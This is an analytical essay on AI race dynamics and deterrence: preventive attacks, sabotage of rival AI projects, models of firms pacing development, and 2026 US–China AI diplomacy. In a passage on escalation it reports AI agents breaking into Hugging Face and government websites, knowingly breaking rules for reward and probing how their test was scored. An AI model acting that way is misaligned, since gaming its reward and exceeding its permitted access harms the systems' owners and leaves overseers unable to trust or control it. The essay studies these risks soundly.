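A state can also suffer losses in peacetime. Suppose it expects to lose 20 because its rival's AI is pulling ahead. If it waits, it loses 20 if the rival doesn't attack and 50 if the rival does. Striking first still means losing 30, so it becomes the better choice once the chance of a rival attack exceeds one third, down from 60%. If the state expects to lose more than 30 in peacetime, it would do better to launch a preventive attack even if it is sure the rival won't attack.

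This is the central danger in *The Manhattan Trap*. Its argument starts from the belief that justifies racing in the first place, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, its rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A state could avoid this danger in only three ways, and each has a problem:

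| Why the rival might not attack | The problem |
|---|---|
| It doesn't realise what superintelligence could do | Then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it |
| It doesn't know how close the project is | Power use, chip purchases and researchers' movements would probably give the project away |
| It thinks it can still win | The race must be very close, with no time to spare for safety |

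The leader loses its advantage if the rival's spies can steal the model, but preventing theft gives the rival more reason to attack. Strict security may also mean gathering the project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building looks better because it carries a 10% risk rather than a 20% risk. But this comparison leaves out the risk that building provokes a war. If war would be equally bad, building becomes the worse choice once the chance of war exceeds about 11%.

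The argument weakens if AI gives its owner a gradual advantage that rivals can erode, because there is then less reason to race or attack. Rendall and colleagues have other doubts about preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

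### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate its rivals with AI endangers them whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI. The rivals can therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

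The methods range from covertly sabotaging a training run to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, be open about their data centres and build them far from cities. They still want armed forces to adopt AI, so they wouldn't count keeping today's models ready as a bid for dominance. But the same chips can run today's model and train its successor, so it is hard for a rival to tell which they are doing.

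They also claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but there is little public evidence for this. States do consider preventive attacks and sometimes carry them out. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. But no government has publicly admitted sabotaging a rival's AI project to prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage.

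Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see, MAIM requires a state to act against something that hasn't happened yet, inside buildings it can't enter. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the concern that a state might fire missiles at the wrong data centre because its rival has hidden the project. If a rival has ten large data centres and one hosts the project, striking one at random has a 10% chance of hitting the right one, while striking all ten would look like the start of a general war.

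Computing may also become harder to target. If better methods halve the chips a project needs each year, one that needs 100,000 today would need 12,500 in three years, and its developer could spread them over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to delay AI development but not stop it permanently. If developers also become good at resisting cyberattacks, missiles may be the only way left to sabotage a project, which would make the arrangement far more dangerous.

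Deciding where to draw a red line is also hard. Karl Mueller explains in his chapter of the RAND collection that a precise line makes a threat more believable but shows the rival how far it can safely go. Leaders also dislike promises that limit their choices. Continuous updating makes the line harder to draw, because a developer can improve its system a little every month without any single update looking important enough to justify an attack.

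Mueller focuses mainly on preventing such attacks, and some of his options conflict with MAIM. For example, putting valuable sites near civilians can make retaliation more believable, because an attack would cause more outrage. Hendrycks and colleagues want those sites far from civilians so that an attack stays limited.

He also points out that some forms of sabotage take so few resources that a state may try them even when they will probably fail. Suppose an attempt uses 1 unit of resources, has a 2% chance of working and would be worth 100 units if it did. The average gain is 2 − 1 = 1, so it is worth trying. A 10% chance of being caught and punished with a loss of 20 would turn that gain into an average loss of 1. But the rival can't punish a saboteur it can't identify, and Generous and colleagues worry that AI could make confident identification impossible.

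MAIM also works only if both sides believe in it. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and put it to better use. A government with that plan would have little reason to sabotage the companies it hoped to copy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could lead to nuclear escalation too, and they can't say whether deterrence or such a race is more dangerous. Slower development would also leave more time for safety work.

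### Is a model in service a harder target?

No published research seems to compare attacks on a model in training with attacks on one that is already in use. Some differences follow from how the two work:

| | Model in training | Model in permanent use |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Usually one or a few large data centres | Copies on many computers and networks |
| What an attack achieves | Delays a capability the rival doesn't have yet | Interrupts a capability the rival already has |
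| How the owner recovers | Restarts from the last saved version | Runs another copy |
| Ways in | The developer's staff and computers | The same, plus users, data connections and updates |
| How the attack is likely to look | Sabotage of a company | An attack on the armed forces |

A deployed model is probably harder to destroy but easier to break into. A saboteur who can't eliminate every copy might still corrupt the data or insert a fault into an update. But once the model is deployed, it is too late to prevent the rival from getting the capability.

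Permanent readiness therefore shortens the time in which a preventive attack could work. The defence ministry in the earlier example, which had no chips on its secret network, took 174 days to put a finished model into use. A rival could spend that time finding out what the model can do before deciding whether to attack. If installation takes two days, the rival has to decide during training, when even the developer doesn't know how good the model will be.

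Whether this makes an attack more or less likely depends on how worried the rival is. Suppose a decisive model would cost the rival 100 and an attack costs it 30. With a long delay, it can wait and attack only if the model turns out to be decisive. With no delay, it has to compare 30 with its average loss from doing nothing:

| Chance that the model will be decisive | Chance of an attack with a long delay | What the rival does with no delay |
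|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Holds back, because it expects to lose 20 |
| 40% | 40% | Attacks, because it expects to lose 40 |

In the top row, readiness removes a 20% chance of an attack. In the bottom row, it makes an attack certain, even though the model would have had a 60% chance of being harmless. The example assumes that the rival can learn what a finished model does and that attacking later is no harder. Both assumptions are doubtful.

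In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable their rivals are, so a fast and open race could be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. If the risk of a disastrous misjudgement were 3% a year, ten years of uncertainty would carry a total risk of 26%. Halving the period to five years would not reduce the total if it doubled the yearly risk, because the total would then be 27%. Permanent readiness also doesn't match the open race Kreps describes, because so much of it is hidden.

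### Escalation by mistake

Mueller says there is strong historical evidence that wars start because leaders decide to fight them, not by accident. If so, a malfunctioning AI system can't start a war by itself unless it controls weapons on a large scale, which he considers unlikely in the near term.

A fault could still change what leaders believe. If it pushed a government's estimate of the chance of being attacked above its critical risk, the government would have a reason to strike. The war would be deliberate, but it would not have happened without the fault.

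A warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, to use an example from *The Strategy of Conflict*. With a fixed budget, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

Leaders need time to check warnings and to call the other side. Suppose a state gets 20 false warnings a year, and each hour of checking exposes half of the remaining ones. Leaders with six hours to decide would face a false warning they still can't explain about once every three years, while leaders with one hour would face ten a year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that faster military decisions will leave too little time even for a hotline call. They also accept that AI could reduce mistakes if it proves more reliable than people.

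As with nuclear missiles, protected reserves would give leaders more time to check a warning, even if both sides' AI were permanently ready.

Frequent updates add another source of error. If each new version has a 1% chance of a serious fault that testers miss, a ministry that updates monthly has about an 11% chance of installing at least one in a year, compared with 1% if it updates annually. If hurried testing raises the chance per version to 3%, the monthly updater's risk over a year rises to 31%. Some updates repair faults and close security holes, so updating less often isn't necessarily safer. But with frequent updates, officers may have to use a different version in a crisis from the one they learned in exercises.

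We know more about agents that exceed their instructions. Rendall and colleagues cite the official reports on 2026 security incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward, the score that training teaches them to increase. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have had no political aim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

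In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. The public response that month was political and regulatory. A senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, and the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. No government appears to have treated any of the incidents as an attack by a foreign state.

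These agents were being tested or trained, so the incidents don't show that permanent readiness causes such behaviour. But readiness would give agents standing access to important networks and more chances to misbehave. If agents exceed their limits in one task in 100,000, a ministry that runs 1,000 tasks a day will have an incident about every 100 days, and a ministry that runs 100,000 tasks a day will have about one a day.

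Nobody has seen how a government would react to finding a rival's agent in its networks during a crisis. The calm response to the 2026 incidents is a poor guide, because the agents probed websites belonging to the government of OpenAI's own country, and the company admitted what had happened. If an American agent broke into a Chinese defence network, Chinese officials might not believe that the intrusion was unintended. In Payne's simulated crises, too, the other side could not tell an accidental attack from a deliberate one.

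The agent's owner might not know the truth in time either. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

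## Can rivals hold back, and does visible deployment help?

In some formal models, rivals can hold back if a disaster would harm them enough and each would soon notice the other speeding up. Visible deployment helps because a rival can only respond to what it sees. All of this support comes from models with invented numbers. The direct evidence of what companies and governments tried in 2026 is mostly pledges and statements, and little of it covers military AI in a way that anyone could check.

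### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

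A firm that races develops at full speed. A firm that paces reaches the threshold and then advances only as fast as safety does. Each firm's profit depends on its own capability, A, and its rival's, B:

profit = e^(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate r, and safety advances at speed g, where full speed is 1.

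Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. Each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1 if both race side by side, and at half that rate if both pace. Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's growth rate by 0.5 but removes the hazard, so both firms prefer it when the hazard is above 0.5.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps advancing. It loses α × (1 − g) = 1 in growth. Only a hazard above 1 would make a leader slow down, at least for a while, against a rival that always races. This gives three regions:

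| Hazard | Chance of disaster within one unit of time | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.37 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

Each value is a firm's total discounted profits, as a multiple of its current rate of profit. Pacing is worth 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 at any hazard, because firms that pace are never exposed to it. Racing is worth 1 ÷ (2 + hazard).

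In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead could wait for its rival to catch up. If both firms then paced, the leader would do better by waiting. If the rival is going to race regardless, the leader gets 0.340 by waiting and 0.345 by racing at once, so it races.

Restraint also has to start early, because models already above the threshold keep producing risk during a pause, and the firms lose growth while they wait. At a hazard of 0.9, two equal firms would stop racing and wait only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time.

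Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that pace give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower boundary between the regions would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the upper one from 1 to 0.4. Firms facing a hazard of 0.3 could then sustain pacing, which they could not do before.

### Why a secret sprint pays

So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, L, during which each firm's new model is hidden from its rival. In the middle region, each firm paces as long as its rival appears to be pacing, and races forever once it sees that the rival has not been pacing.

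A firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but at the same speed, so it never closes the gap. In the example, with a constant hazard λ, the secret sprint is worth:

1/(1.5 + λ) − [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)] × e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)

Pacing lasts only if this is no more than 0.4:

| Deployment lag | Value of a secret sprint at hazard 0.7 | Value of a secret sprint at hazard 0.9 |
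|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.360 |
| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.410 |
| **Longest lag at which pacing lasts** | **0.20** | **0.61** |

Firms can sustain pacing with any lag when the hazard is above 1, but they can't sustain it below 0.5, even with a very short lag. With a lag of 0.5, they can sustain it at a hazard of 0.9 but not at 0.7.

With a lag of 0.20, the cheat's lead makes its profits about 10% higher than in an equal race. With a lag of 0.61, they are about 36% higher. At 0.9, the firms can tolerate the larger temptation because the danger is greater.

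If one unit of time were a year, the two limits would be about 10 and 32 weeks. But a hazard of 0.7 would then mean a 50% chance of disaster in a year of racing, and with a discount rate of 3, firms would value next year's profits at a twentieth of today's. The example illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate of how long real companies can keep their models hidden.

A short lag doesn't guarantee restraint either. In the middle region, both firms racing remains an equilibrium however quickly they see each other's models.

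### What visible deployment can and can't do

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't discuss military readiness. Applying their model to readiness is an inference, and it suggests that two equally ready states could have opposite effects on restraint.

If a state promptly puts each new AI model into public use, its rival soon learns what the AI can do. The state then gains little by cheating, because the rival responds quickly. If the state instead installs the AI on a secret network within two days, it is just as ready, but its rival may not find out for a year. In the theoretical model, that would be a long lag, because the lag is how long the rival keeps holding back without knowing.

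The limits of 0.20 and 0.61 don't depend on the model's simplification that a hidden capability earns nothing until it is deployed. If a secret system brought profit and risk immediately, the cheat would still have the same period without a response from its rival. But the limits would be shorter if a hidden system could speed up its developer's research.

By this reasoning, Hegseth's 30-day rule is less threatening than it sounds, because Chinese researchers can often test a newly released model before most Pentagon staff use it. Giving the government new models before their release may improve security, but by the same reasoning it is more threatening, because it lengthens the time when only one side knows what the model can do.

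Deployment also shows only the minimum a developer is capable of. A company could release a modest model every month while keeping a much better one private, and its rivals would think they were seeing everything. The lag is short only if the developer releases its best model.

Public release also gives rivals outputs to train on, and a company that hurries a model out to be transparent may skip tests. A developer can avoid both problems by letting an outside evaluator see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this, and name METR as the kind of organisation that could do it. The evaluator would report a sprint while the model was still inside the company, so the lag would shrink without a public release.

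Openness made some races more dangerous in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but players in those models choose only once before the winner is decided. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, players can keep responding, so a firm that sees a rival pull ahead can punish that rival. Openness should therefore help more in a long competition with many releases than in the last few weeks before a release that both sides think will decide the race.

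The punishment is also harsh, because a single sighting of a rival above the agreed pace starts a permanent race. That works in a model where firms observe each other perfectly, but real estimates of a rival's capability are poor. If each quarter carried a 2% chance of wrongly finding a rival above the agreed pace, there would be about a one in three chance that a mistake ended the arrangement within five years. Governments would need some way to question a finding before acting on it.

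### Why danger deters here but not in Tan's model

Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model but deters nobody in Tan's preemption game. The models are based on different assumptions about what the rival does.

Tan assumes the rival is about to deploy anyway, so the harm from a disaster doesn't affect the decision. But when two firms are pacing, there is no hazard until one speeds up. A firm that raises the hazard from zero to 0.9 by racing exposes both itself and its rival to that increase. In the example, a greater hazard reduces the value of racing from 0.43 to 0.31, which is below the value of pacing, unchanged at 0.4.

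Tan's result holds again if the rival is already racing, as it does in the model of Abraham and colleagues. A firm that slows down then loses profit without making anyone safer, because its rival alone sets the frontier.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also pause, resume and retaliate, whereas Tan's game ends at the first deployment. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the competition of 2026, in which the lead changes hands every few months.

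Warnings about AI disasters could therefore encourage restraint among rivals who believe the others might also hold back. If rivals no longer believe this, the warnings would frighten them without making them more careful.

### When a state would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. They model two states that can each pause, at no risk, or race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1. The result depends on the size of the leader's advantage, how much a state loses if its rival wins safely, how uncertain the technology is, and the harm from a catastrophe, C.

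In a simplified version with invented odds, the states are equally capable and defeat is worth nothing. Each wins half the time if both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. When B pauses, A gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C) by racing, so it should pause if C is above 1.5. When B races, A should pause only if C is above 7.5. If C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each state should do what it expects the other to do.

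It takes less danger to make rivals hold back when they are less hostile. If a safe defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, because the loser shared in the benefits, the two thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 3.25.

Roussel and colleagues call the possible outcomes four "worlds":

| World | What happens | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | The states are close and the cost of catastrophe seems low |
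| Trust | Both pause or both race | The cost is high enough for a joint pause, but not for pausing alone |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The cost is so high that racing makes no sense for either |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader would probably win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

American officials seem to fear the last of these. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both paused or both raced, but only 70% if it paused alone, and C is 2. If the leader pauses, the laggard gets 0.10 by pausing and 0.165 by racing, so it races. Even then, the leader gets 0.61 by pausing and 0.465 by racing, so pausing is rational although its rival exploits it.

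The thresholds depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys that asked AI researchers about various kinds of bad outcome. They warn that the figure is very uncertain. If the risk were 5%, the thresholds in the first example would rise from 1.5 and 7.5 to 6.5 and 27.5. A government that thought the technology this safe would agree even to a joint pause only if it considered a catastrophe at least 6.5 times as bad as victory was good.

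They argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly perceive the danger. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, such as one in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The letters and polls show concern among researchers and the public, but they are much weaker evidence about the handful of officials in Washington and Beijing who would decide. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban.

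Like the pauses proposed for American companies, a moratorium would leave existing models in use, so it wouldn't limit today's readiness.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Restraint can take forms other than a pause. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how a United States with far more powerful AI than anyone else could give other countries less reason to launch a preventive attack, by persuading them that it wouldn't use this AI to threaten their survival.

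A government can promise restraint without meaning it, and making a sacrifice to show sincerity doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 30 to any American government, and that an aggressive one would gain another 100 by later dominating its rivals. A peaceful government would give up as much as 30 to make a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would give up even more, because it has more to gain from being left alone, so the gesture doesn't show rivals which kind of government they face.

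A deposit works better. If the government hands over 110 and gets it back only if it keeps its word, a peaceful government loses nothing, while an aggressive one would give up 110 to gain 100. But Patell and Guest point out that AI might make a state so rich that a deposit that looks enormous today would seem trivial later. They also note that governments change, so a sincere promise from one president may not bind the next.

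A state could go further and make the hostile act impossible, for example by building AI that lacks dangerous capabilities or refuses to use them against other countries. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to be confident that the models they knew about had these limits and that there were no secret models without them. Showing that there are no secret models is especially hard, and might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

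One of their more practical ideas is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. This conflicts with the policy behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A government could write limits into its own models, but if it objects so strongly to a supplier's restrictions, it will struggle to convince a rival that it wants to restrict itself.

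Rivals may not need complete reassurance, though. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get that advantage, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to crush China. The overall chance of being crushed is then 10%. If being crushed is a loss of 400 and a preventive attack is a loss of 30, holding back has an expected loss of 40, so China should attack. A few imperfect measures might be enough to halve the last chance to 20%, which would cut the expected loss from holding back to 20, and China should then hold back.

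Patell and Guest also give a reason to doubt that visible commercial deployment reassures anyone by itself. Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival can learn from a public release what a model can do, but may still assume that the government already has something better or plans to use this one in unannounced ways.

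### What companies and governments tried in 2026

Several of these ideas became live proposals during 2026. They differ in whether they make capability visible, whether anyone could check them, and whether they apply to armed forces:

| Measure | Makes capability visible? | Can anyone verify it? | Covers military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Not directly, but it asks for tools to help with pacing | There is nothing to verify yet | Only through the models that armed forces buy |
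| Evaluators inside AI companies, September | Yes, if they see unreleased models and report on them | Yes, in companies that admit them | Not once a model is on a secret network |
| White House accord, September | To auditors and boards, not necessarily to rivals | An auditor could check, but nobody can enforce it | It applies to companies, not the Pentagon |
| US–China dialogue, September | A little, if the two sides share testing methods | No public method | The planned talks include human control of AI |
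| US–China alert channel, September | Only after something goes wrong | Partly, when the victim can trace an incident | Not stated |
| Human involvement in major military action, November | No | No public method | Yes |

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. They were asking for less than a pause. Their request fits the models fairly well, because firms in the middle region can hold back only if they can see what their rivals are doing.

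In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Fudenberg and Koh also name Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, as a supporter.

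OpenAI's pledge may matter more than the endorsements. An evaluator inside Anthropic can reassure OpenAI that Anthropic isn't sprinting in secret, but can't stop OpenAI from sprinting. Pacing can last only if each firm's own lag is short enough. If the hazard were 0.7 and evaluators cut Anthropic's lag from 0.5 to 0.1 while a rival's stayed at 0.5, the rival would still gain by cheating (0.427 against 0.4).

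The same applies between countries, which have made no equivalent pledges. Chinese developers have not joined the scheme, as far as is publicly known, and Chinese officials might not believe a report from an American evaluator. An evaluator at OpenAI also would not learn what the Pentagon did with a model after delivery.

Some critics of pacing, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among market leaders to slow down looks much like a cartel. Giving evaluators access is easier to defend than agreeing on a pace, because access doesn't by itself limit what anyone produces.

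### Washington's answer

The American government did not take up the idea of slowing down. The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley called it unilateral disarmament. Trump told reporters at the September summit with Xi that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

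On 29 September Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. He called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Auditors could still shorten the lag, in much the same way as Amodei's evaluators, if they looked at unreleased models and published what they found. If they checked only whether a company followed its own procedures and reported the results to its board, rivals would learn almost nothing. The accord doesn't bind the armed forces and has no Chinese members.

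Trump's view of the stakes makes restraint harder to justify. At a press conference on 20 November, he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. If he means it literally, he believes the loser gets nothing. In the simplified moratorium example, that belief raised the thresholds from 0.25 and 3.25 to 1.5 and 7.5.

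### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and China's State Council said "in November 2026".

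The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses the name China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The name itself hardly matters, but if the two sides give different accounts of something this simple, they could easily differ over what counts as a serious incident.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also aimed to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Sharing test methods would be worthwhile because it would make each side's claims about its models easier to interpret, though it wouldn't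 reveal which models either side had.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is not publicly confirmed whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month, as the September texts implied they would.

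Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't say who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked specialists what such a channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

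Triolo's threshold is much lower than Chan's. An agent that quietly got into a ministry's website would set off an alert under Triolo's, but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would give the other side more chances to learn that an intrusion was accidental, but it would also mean admitting to more intrusions. Such incidents already cross borders. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

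Rivals can use a channel to explain an incident only as quickly as their own people can work out what happened. OpenAI took a week to identify its agents after the Hugging Face attack. In a military crisis, a delay like that would be far too long, unless the government could quickly say that it had ordered no attack. The other side would then have to decide whether to believe it, and earlier honest reports might help.

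### A human in major military decisions

The only measure aimed specifically at military use came out of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

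The pledge addresses a real danger, that a system could start a war by itself. But neither "major" nor "involved" has a public definition. If officers working one at a time had approved each of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, they would have had about 86 seconds per target. That would count as human involvement, though most people probably imagine a more careful review.

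It would also be extremely difficult to check. An outside observer can't tell from a missile or a failed power station whether a person made the decision, and neither government has announced a way to find out. Records of who approved what might settle the question afterwards, but a state would probably not show them to its enemy during a war.

The pledge also doesn't limit readiness. Both countries could keep their best models permanently connected to their weapons and planning systems, and update them every month, while a person still gave the final order. Human approval could become the slowest step, which would put pressure on commanders to shorten it. A rule setting a minimum decision time would address that pressure more directly, although it would be no easier to verify.

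Bessent presented the agreement as separate from the competition. According to AsiaOne, he thought American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Limits on chips slow a rival whether or not it agrees, so they don't depend on trust. But they also give the rival less reason to reveal its computing capacity, which inspectors would have to count if the two countries ever tried to verify a slower pace. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that AI chips and export controls remained among the main disputes, with the two leaders due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
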